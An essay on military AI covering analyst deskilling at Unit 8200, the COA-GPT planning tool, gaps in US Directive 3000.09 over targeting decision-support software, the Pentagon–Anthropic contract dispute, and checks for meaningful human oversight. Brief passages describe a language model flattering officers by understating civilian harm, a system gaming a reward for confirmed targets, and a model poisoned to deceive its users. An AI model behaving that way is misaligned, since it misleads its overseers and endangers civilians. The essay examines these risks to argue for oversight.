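Critics often cite Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, as a place where machines displaced human skill. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Washington Post investigation. Yossi Sariel, who took command in February 2021, had written a book under a pen name predicting that within five years technology could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialize in foreign languages. Three people familiar with the changes told the newspaper that under Sariel and other leaders the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One of them said that by the day of the Hamas attack on October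 7, 2023, 60% of the unit worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier.

The software was not yet a good substitute for the linguists. An internal audit found that one language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer, and some programs could not process important slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as a code word for a bomb. The software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit, so analysts received a great many useless intercepts. An Arabic specialist would have been more likely to hear the difference.

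Two former senior commanders told the Washington Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason the 7 October attack surprised Israel. They said it had weakened a "culture of warning" in which even a junior analyst could go over a superior's head and brief the top commanders. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

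If this is accurate, Unit 8200 lost abilities mostly because it let linguists go, not because they forgot their Arabic through lack of practice, which is the kind of loss Bainbridge described. The remedy would be to hire linguists rather than run drills. The 60% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a share of staff. If the unit had grown by three-quarters over the decade, it would have had as many non-technical staff as before. Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may have lost out in the reorganization. Sariel declined to comment, and the IDF's published reply dealt with targeting.

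The analyst's story is poor evidence of lost skill, because she used hers well. She saw the danger, but people higher up did not act on her warning. The same is true of the young women who watched the border cameras. Several of them later told Israeli journalists that they had reported unusual Hamas training for months and that their superiors had dismissed the reports.

The IDF's own inquiries, which it summarized publicly in February 2025, help to explain why. They attributed the failure mainly to a false view of Hamas. Intelligence officers had believed for years that the movement was deterred and preferred governing Gaza to fighting a major war. They knew of its attack plan but thought it unrealistic. The army's worst-case scenario was a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. The night before the attack, officers learned that Hamas members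 had switched their phones to Israeli SIM cards, but they settled on harmless explanations. The army was investigating itself, and a panel of former senior officers later judged several of the inquiries inadequate. But the findings are at least as embarrassing to the army as overreliance on technology would have been, so it probably did not choose them to protect its reputation.

Intelligence services can misjudge an enemy without AI. In 1973, Israeli intelligence chiefs clung to a theory that Egypt would not attack, and the Agranat Commission blamed them for it. More Arabic specialists in 2023 might have produced more warnings, but their commanders would probably have interpreted them the same way.

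Technology may have made the false view more comfortable. Blaise Misztal, an American policy analyst whom Israeli intelligence briefed in 2021, told the Washington Post that the Israelis believed their sensors gave them "a very good picture of what was happening inside" Gaza. Someone who thinks hundreds of sensors would reveal an invasion has less reason to listen to one worried analyst. Such overreliance could have affected even officers whose own skills were intact.

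### The thinly held fence

On the border itself, technology replaced people more directly. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, argued two weeks after the attack that Hamas had bypassed the equipment, which had not malfunctioned in the usual engineering sense. Drones dropped explosives on communications towers and remote-controlled machine guns, snipers shot out cameras, and bulldozers broke through the fence. Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes, more than the Iron Dome air defence system could handle. Its fighters then met few soldiers, because the IDF had left the Gaza border minimally staffed.

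Carchidi calls this human strategic error but does not clear technology of all blame. The IDF thought it could keep fewer soldiers at the fence because it had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. It had also shifted its attention to the West Bank, and he leaves open which consideration came first. He wrote before any inquiry had reported, but the later findings fit his main argument fairly well.

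Bainbridge worried about an operator who has to take over from a failed machine and no longer knows how. At many points along the fence, hardly any soldiers were there to take over, and more practice would not have changed that. Those who were there had not necessarily become worse at guarding a border.

### Plans in seconds

Staff planning is a better place to look for deskilling in Bainbridge's sense, because officers keep their jobs while software takes over the work that kept them in practice. COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planning tool, shows what that would involve. COA stands for "course of action", the army's term for one possible way of carrying out a mission. Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) built the tool on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without training the model further.

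The model's only military information beyond its general knowledge comes from the tool's instructions, which assign it the role of commander's assistant and give a few lines of doctrine, such as the names of the forms of attack and defence. The commander then supplies the mission, a description of the ground, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and coordinates. The model writes a plan with a name, a short justification and one order for each friendly unit, and other software draws the plan on a map. The commander can ask for changes in plain English. After the commander approves a plan, the program simulates it several times and reports the score and the losses on each side.

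Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges and capture a position beyond it. The game's standard software controlled the 17 defenders, most of which moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, plans based on text alone beat the earlier AI systems on average. The best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

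The comparison with the human expert put COA-GPT at somewhat of a disadvantage. The expert moved units with a mouse throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start and could not react. This probably also explains why it lost more friendly units than the other methods did. However, the best score was partly due to the people who wrote the feedback, which consisted of the same two instructions every time. Both contained sound tactical advice, such as sending the aircraft against the enemy's aircraft.

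No military staff planned the same mission by the usual method, so the test cannot show whether the tool plans better than officers do. It also did not measure how using such a tool affects officers. Models have become much better since GPT-4, and a version of the tool built today would very likely write better plans. Loss of skill would then be a greater concern, because officers would have less reason to write their own plans.

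### Body counts in a video game

Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army objects mainly to how COA-GPT scores plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares the scoring with the Pentagon's use of enemy body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War under US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. The tool awards ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each friendly unit that crosses a bridge, and deducts ten for each friendly unit that retreats across one or is lost. Leaving the bridges aside, a plan that destroys all 17 enemy units and loses ten friendly ones scores 70 points, the same as a plan that destroys seven and loses none, though few commanders would consider the two equally good.

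The comparison with Vietnam is only partly fair. One reason the body count failed was that units exaggerated it to please their superiors, which nobody can do in a simulation. Gallitelli is more convincing about what the score leaves out. The score doesn't reward an encirclement that makes the enemy surrender, or penalize killing civilians or turning the population against the army. The simulation also has no "fog of war", because the tool receives the exact position of every enemy unit.

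At the battle of Wadi Saluki in 2006, the division's planners accepted a mistaken report from the infantry, and the tanks were ambushed. A planning tool that used the same report would have routed the tanks through the same ambush. Gallitelli wants a future version to reason with probabilities and give a confidence level for each plan. That would help with doubts the staff has entered, but not with an error nobody has suspected.

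Gallitelli also sees advantages. A human staff usually has time to compare two or three courses of action, while the software can produce dozens, and an officer who studied 30 ways of crossing a river might learn more than one who wrote two. Another advantage he lists is that the tool reduces "reliance on the training or experience of individual planners". That would help an exhausted headquarters, but it also removes the need for skilled planners in an army, which then has little reason to train them.

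### Officers' judgment

Some senior officers share the concern. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, told Defense One that with more use of AI "you will use your brain in a different way", and that people must stay able to criticize what it shows them. Washington Technology published the remark in March 2026 in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, which reports little evidence that the Pentagon is keeping AI users sharp or even monitoring how the technology affects them. A former senior official who had helped introduce AI in combat settings thought the speed of deployment might be the reason.

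In the same article, Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who contributed to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, argues that language models tend towards tidy, step-by-step reasoning and may discourage experienced intelligence analysts from following hunches. Analysts sometimes spot the rare exception by following such hunches. His concern is plausible, but hunches also produce false alarms, and the article includes no measurements of analysts at work.

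Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, make the broader argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that relying on a machine's answers can cause "moral deskilling", even when those answers are better than the officer's own would have been. They draw on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation requires when no rule settles it. Aristotle thought that people acquire it by repeatedly making decisions. An officer who repeatedly accepts a machine's answer forms the habit of not deliberating.

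Their essay contains no data. An obvious objection is that commanders have always had other people draft their plans, and few think that having a staff ruins a general's judgment. Software that drafts for generals likewise does them little harm. The harm, if there is any, falls on the majors who draft today's plans and will be the generals of 15 years from now. Drafting is slow and often tedious, but it teaches young officers that a road on the map may not carry tanks or that two battalions can't use the same bridge at once. The army may not notice any loss of skill until these majors are in command.

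### Practising without the tools

Many armies already switch equipment off in training. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, the opposing force jams radios and satellite navigation, so units have to use paper maps. The US Navy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars but resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could interfere with GPS.

Ringquist and Thompson propose teaching staff planning both with and without AI, because headquarters will sometimes have to manage without it. Gallitelli proposes live exercises in which both sides plan with AI, so that instructors can see which commanders trust it too much and which trust it too little. Practice without AI maintains officers' own planning skills. Gallitelli's exercises would teach them to use AI critically, but that is little help when it is unavailable.

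Staffs could also plan by hand before consulting the software. Sánchez recommends that doctors likewise form their own hypotheses before looking at the machine's, but acknowledges that nobody has estimated the effect on patients. Developing courses of action takes hours and sometimes days, according to Gallitelli, so a headquarters that did all of it twice would lose the speed it bought the software for. A ten-minute sketch of the plan before anyone opens the tool might preserve much of the benefit, since deciding where to attack and why takes more judgment than filling in the timings.

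There seem to be no published tests of whether these remedies preserve soldiers' skills. An exercise under jamming shows whether a unit coped, but not whether earlier practice helped. The nearest evidence is civilian. In the school mathematics experiment that *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes, unrestricted AI lowered students' later scores, but a tutor program that guided them largely removed the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback encouraging people to think about their own thinking reduced how much work they handed to a language model. That may help people keep their skills, but it doesn't show that they did.

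Occasional exercises without AI may not be enough to preserve basic skills. The doctors in the Polish study worked without AI for nearly half of their examinations after the system arrived, far more practice than any army gets from a few days a year with the network off. If the AI caused the fall in their performance, regular practice did not prevent it. Practice may also need to include something like an instructor who points out what the person missed.

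Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, might require the greatest investment in training. Armies, however, tend to buy planning software to save resources. Gallitelli lists smaller headquarters among its advantages, since they are easier to move and hide, but the officers who remain will have more to do and less time to practise.

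## Rules on human control and the gap on decision support

Practising without AI helps officers stay able to question a machine, but a busy headquarters will probably skip the practice unless someone requires it. US military policy requires operators of autonomous weapons to train on what those weapons can and cannot do. The policy covers only weapon systems, so it does not require similar training for officers who use software to choose targets.

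### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change". The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

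The directive does not define "appropriate". Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the US chose this wording deliberately, so that it would fit every kind of system and keep people responsible even when a weapon acts by itself.

The directive also doesn't require a human in the loop. It allows the military to build autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can choose and attack targets on their own once switched on. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, for example by sending a drone only into an area where every vehicle belongs to the enemy. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe how US forces work, but the directive doesn't require it.

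Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check that operators can exercise judgment, testing is realistic, training is adequate and lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank targets, as long as the operator chooses which ones to engage. The selection has to be fairly specific, so an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not "any tank of this model". The rules apply to four typical systems roughly as follows.

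| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No |
| A tank sight that ranks targets for the gunner to choose from | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
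| A headquarters program that ranks targets but controls no weapon | Probably not | No |

The last answer follows from a clause in the directive that excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive therefore covers target-ranking software that is part of a tank, but probably not software that runs on a server and sends its ranked list to a staff officer.

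### Software that is not a weapon

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that this exclusion leaves out some of the most influential software in modern war. They think decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because officials presume that software which only advises preserves human judgment. But these systems select and frame the options before a person sees them, and produce recommendations faster than people can verify them.

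In one example, new intelligence shows that a target is about to move. An analyst asks the system for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the risk to civilians. This is how the process should work, but all three people rely on the estimate. If it is too low, they may make a careful decision and still kill far more people than they intended.

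The memo lists several ways the software could produce a bad estimate or recommendation. An enemy might corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. A language model might give officers the answers they want and understate the expected civilian harm. A system rewarded for confirmed targets might favour unimportant ones that are easy to confirm. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo documents no strike in which one of them caused the error. The argument for regulation is stronger where it rests on ordinary faults, such as out-of-date records, which can occur without an enemy attack or a deceptive model.

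Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. Under their proposal, a named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that used AI to generate targets or recommend force. Operators would have to review every machine-generated target carefully at each stage. The system would keep logs that people could read, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare.

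CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) instead proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even if the software only commands other machines. That would cover a program directing a swarm of drones. Read strictly, this definition would still exclude a system like Maven whenever a person approves each strike, which is the case that worries Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

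Treating targeting software as a semi-autonomous weapon would be a modest step, because such weapons are exempt from the senior review. But the Pentagon would have to test the software under realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it, make its data sources auditable, and certify that its operators had been trained. These tests would give the military an error rate for the software, though it might not publish the figure.

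### Does existing law already cover it?

The Pentagon's answer to such proposals is that people are already responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". Whether or not they use AI, the law of war requires those who plan or order an attack to take feasible steps to verify that the target is a military one, and to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm.

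This view has the advantage of not depending on a definition of AI that will become outdated, and it gives officers no excuse to blame a computer. It also avoids the practical difficulty, under the wider rule, of deciding where decision support ends. Maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts all shape decisions to use force, and few people want senior officials to review each one.

However, the law has few rules on how to build or test a tool. Whether someone acted lawfully depends mostly on what they knew, or should have known, at the time. If a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, and the analyst, the lawyer and the commander each reasonably rely on it, they may all have acted lawfully even though the strike killed patients. Command responsibility in the strict legal sense fits even less well, because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes,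 and software cannot commit a crime.

The existence of Directive 3000.09 also counts against the Pentagon's position. The law of war already applied to autonomous weapons in 2012, but the Pentagon decided that it also needed rules on their design, testing and training. If the law alone was not enough for weapons, it is hard to see why it should be enough for software that recommends targets.

An article on the Australian Army's website The Cove makes a similar concession in practice. It finds that Australia's allies word their policies on human control differently but share "one legal substrate". It offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

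### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to change its contract. The changes would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). President Donald Trump barred the federal government from using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared them a supply-chain risk.

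Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said his main concern was that military users might come to depend on a single tool they could not trust. According to Washington Technology, he gave the example of a rogue developer who poisons a model so that it fails or deceives its users. The Pentagon's position also has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The CSIS paper similarly argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive's decision can affect it.

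An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company was mainly worried about reliability, because it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. It also could not see how the military was using the model, and learned only afterwards that planners had used it for the US raid into Venezuela on 3 January.

The two safeguards that Anthropic defended, against fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, did not cover that concern. Neither applies when a model compiles a target list for an officer to approve. Even if the company had won on both, the military could still have used Claude to rank targets in Iran. Much of the public dispute was about fully autonomous weapons, while the military was already using the model for decision support.

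Each side had a reasonable point about control. No commander can plan an operation around a tool that its maker might switch off partway through, but the maker usually knows more than the user about where a model fails. A contract could bar the supplier from interfering and still require it to disclose test results and name the tasks for which it has not tested the model.

The government's side of the argument became policy on 5 June, when Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to LexBlog (2026), agencies are to use contract clauses to prevent any company from blocking, disabling or materially modifying a military AI system. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds that agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In March military planners were still using Claude, including in the Middle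 East, while the Pentagon worked to replace it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished replacing it or whether the two sides have settled any of their dispute.

### A rewrite due in September

NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by about 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

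People disagree about the purpose of the rewrite. The memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, calls for an update that will "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned the Pentagon that a hurried revision could shorten testing, weaken safeguards and reduce the room for human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon and later helped run the West Point experiment, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

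Horowitz's reassurance is more convincing for weapons than for decision support. Soldiers soon notice when a missile misses, and they complain. But if a program ranks the wrong house first, the strike may hit that house accurately, and the people who ordered it may never learn that the family inside had no connection with the enemy.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving quickly on the weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the systems should cost less than what the enemy loses to them or spends to stop them.

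Congress may act before the Pentagon does. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang reports that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop covered systems, and that the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository and study how AI affects essential military skills. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without an appropriate level of human judgment. That wording would apply to decision support, which the directive does not cover.

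But the bill doesn't explain what such judgment involves, and the House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The rules also need people to enforce them. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work against a real enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Weapons talks and wider declarations

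Like the US directive, the main international talks give little attention to decision-support software. A United Nations group of government experts meets in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the group's long focus on the last step of targeting, where a weapon applies force, has overshadowed software used earlier. Kahn notes that the group's draft text mentions automation bias, but in a discussion of weapons.

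The group was supposed to finish its work in time for a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. An agreement limited to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person gives the order to attack in both cases.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people, and for limits on the rest. Its proposed ban does not cover decision support either. But in 2024 it separately published an expert consultation and a commissioned study on AI in decisions to use force. Its law and policy blog also published an article that year on the proper role of such tools, titled "Supporting Humans, Not Replacing Them".

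The broader declarations do cover decision support, because they concern military AI in general. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under it, states should train people who use military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Separate summits on responsible military AI in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña have produced similar principles. None of these documents is legally binding. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the resulting document, and the United States and China were not among them.

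States have therefore discussed binding rules for systems that decide alone and agreed on voluntary principles for systems that advise. There is a case for this split, because a treaty can ban a type of weapon more easily than a way of using software. An inspector can examine a missile, but learning whether officers read the files they approve would take weeks of observation in a headquarters. Nadibaidze and colleagues suggest combining practical guidance and training with new legal rules or standards that develop from practice.

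### What an approval is worth

Many of these policies, and most public assurances, rely on a human in the loop. Kahn calls the protection this is supposed to provide a myth. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine doesn't make the combination safe and may add to the burden on someone already under stress. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, an F/A-18 pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the computer flies the launch more safely, but the pilot is still responsible for the aircraft.

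The example shows that more human control is not always better, but it applies poorly to targeting, because human judgment is worth more where the machine's accuracy is harder to establish. Engineers know what a good launch looks like and can measure thousands of them. Nobody has a comparable record of which people on a target list were fighters, and a wrong choice may never be discovered.

Defenders of required approval want it for a different reason, so that someone must answer for the decision. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former US Army Ranger officer, gives an example. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, two Rangers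 were wounded, and Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Ramos thinks software comparing the sensor feeds might have revealed a contradiction and changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because he doubts that machines can judge intent in the confusion of close combat. His account supports the defenders' argument about responsibility, but it is hardly evidence that a human catches mistakes, because he was wrong despite having several sources and time to ask questions.

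*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to prevent it. That power is central to the disagreement. Ramos could have refused permission, so it was fair for him to accept the blame. An analyst with 20 seconds for each name, no access to the evidence and a superior demanding more targets has little such power. Although the analyst gives the approval, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set those conditions.

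Required approval is therefore worth keeping, because without it investigators may have nobody to question afterwards. But they should also look beyond the person who approved the strike. If an officer orders a staff of ten to approve 2,000 targets in a night, a record of that order matters more than the staff's signatures.

### Conditions an inspector could check

Meaningful human control requires time, information and authority, and an army can test for all three. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers can monitor a system only if they have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must also be able to act and have a workable action to take. In 2025, CSET proposed more specific measures for military decision support. Commanders would specify when and where a unit may use a tool, operators would pass examinations, and units would renew their certification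 regularly. The table combines these ideas with checks suggested by the failures reported in Gaza and elsewhere.

| Condition | What an inspector could examine | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The order stating where, when and against which targets the unit may use the tool | A unit uses a tool in a city after testing it only in open desert |
| Qualified operators | Examination results for everyone who reviews targets | Untrained staff fill in when the unit is busy |
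| Time to review | Logs of how long each reviewer had each file open | Reviews get shorter as the queue gets longer |
| A second source | The origin of each piece of evidence | Both sources depend on the same phone |
| Records of overrules | Each rejected recommendation, the reason and the result | Reviewers reject far fewer targets than an audit finds to be wrong |

A minimum review time is useful only if it can slow the work down. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each target and can concentrate for six hours of a shift. That reviewer can handle 36 targets. If the software produces 100, the unit needs two more reviewers or must leave 64 targets for later. If the rules let one person clear all 100 in that shift, they set no minimum review time in practice. Long logged times don't prove that reviewers were careful, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

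A second source helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first source's. If phone data wrongly identifies ten people in every 100, and an informant would wrongly confirm one of those ten, requiring both sources leaves one wrong person on the list. But if the informant's report is based on the same phone data, it may confirm all ten. The agreement between Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners was much less reassuring if they were looking at the same figures on the same smoky ridge.

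Records of overrules show the maximum number of errors that reviewers could have caught. If an independent audit of a random sample finds that 10% of the software's recommendations are wrong, a unit that received 1,000 should have had about 100 bad ones. If its reviewers overruled 12, they caught at most 12 of the 100. If they overruled 150, an inspector could not tell from the count how many of the bad ones they caught, and would have to compare the rejections with the audit.

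Adding reviewers can also make oversight worse. In a hiring example that Gaube and colleagues used to try out their framework, two people shared the oversight, and each might have left a problem for the other to deal with. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander could do the same with a target. Reviewing a target at every stage, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose, works best if each person answers a different question, such as whether this is the right man, whether the strike is lawful or whether it is worth the risk.

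No one has yet shown that any of these conditions reduces wrongful strikes. Gaube and colleagues found that their framework helped people notice gaps in oversight, but they did not show that it prevents harm, and none of their four cases was military. CSET based its measures on safety programmes that the armed services already use for accidents, which makes them practical but unproven for targeting.

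CSET also wants each unit to have a responsible-AI officer who records the system's faults and the users' mistakes and reports them to a higher authority. That officer would need some independence from the commander whose unit is making the mistakes, particularly if the commander also decides promotions. A unit must be able to lose its certification. An army that means to enforce this must be ready to take a targeting tool away from a headquarters mid-campaign, when its commander is asking for more targets.
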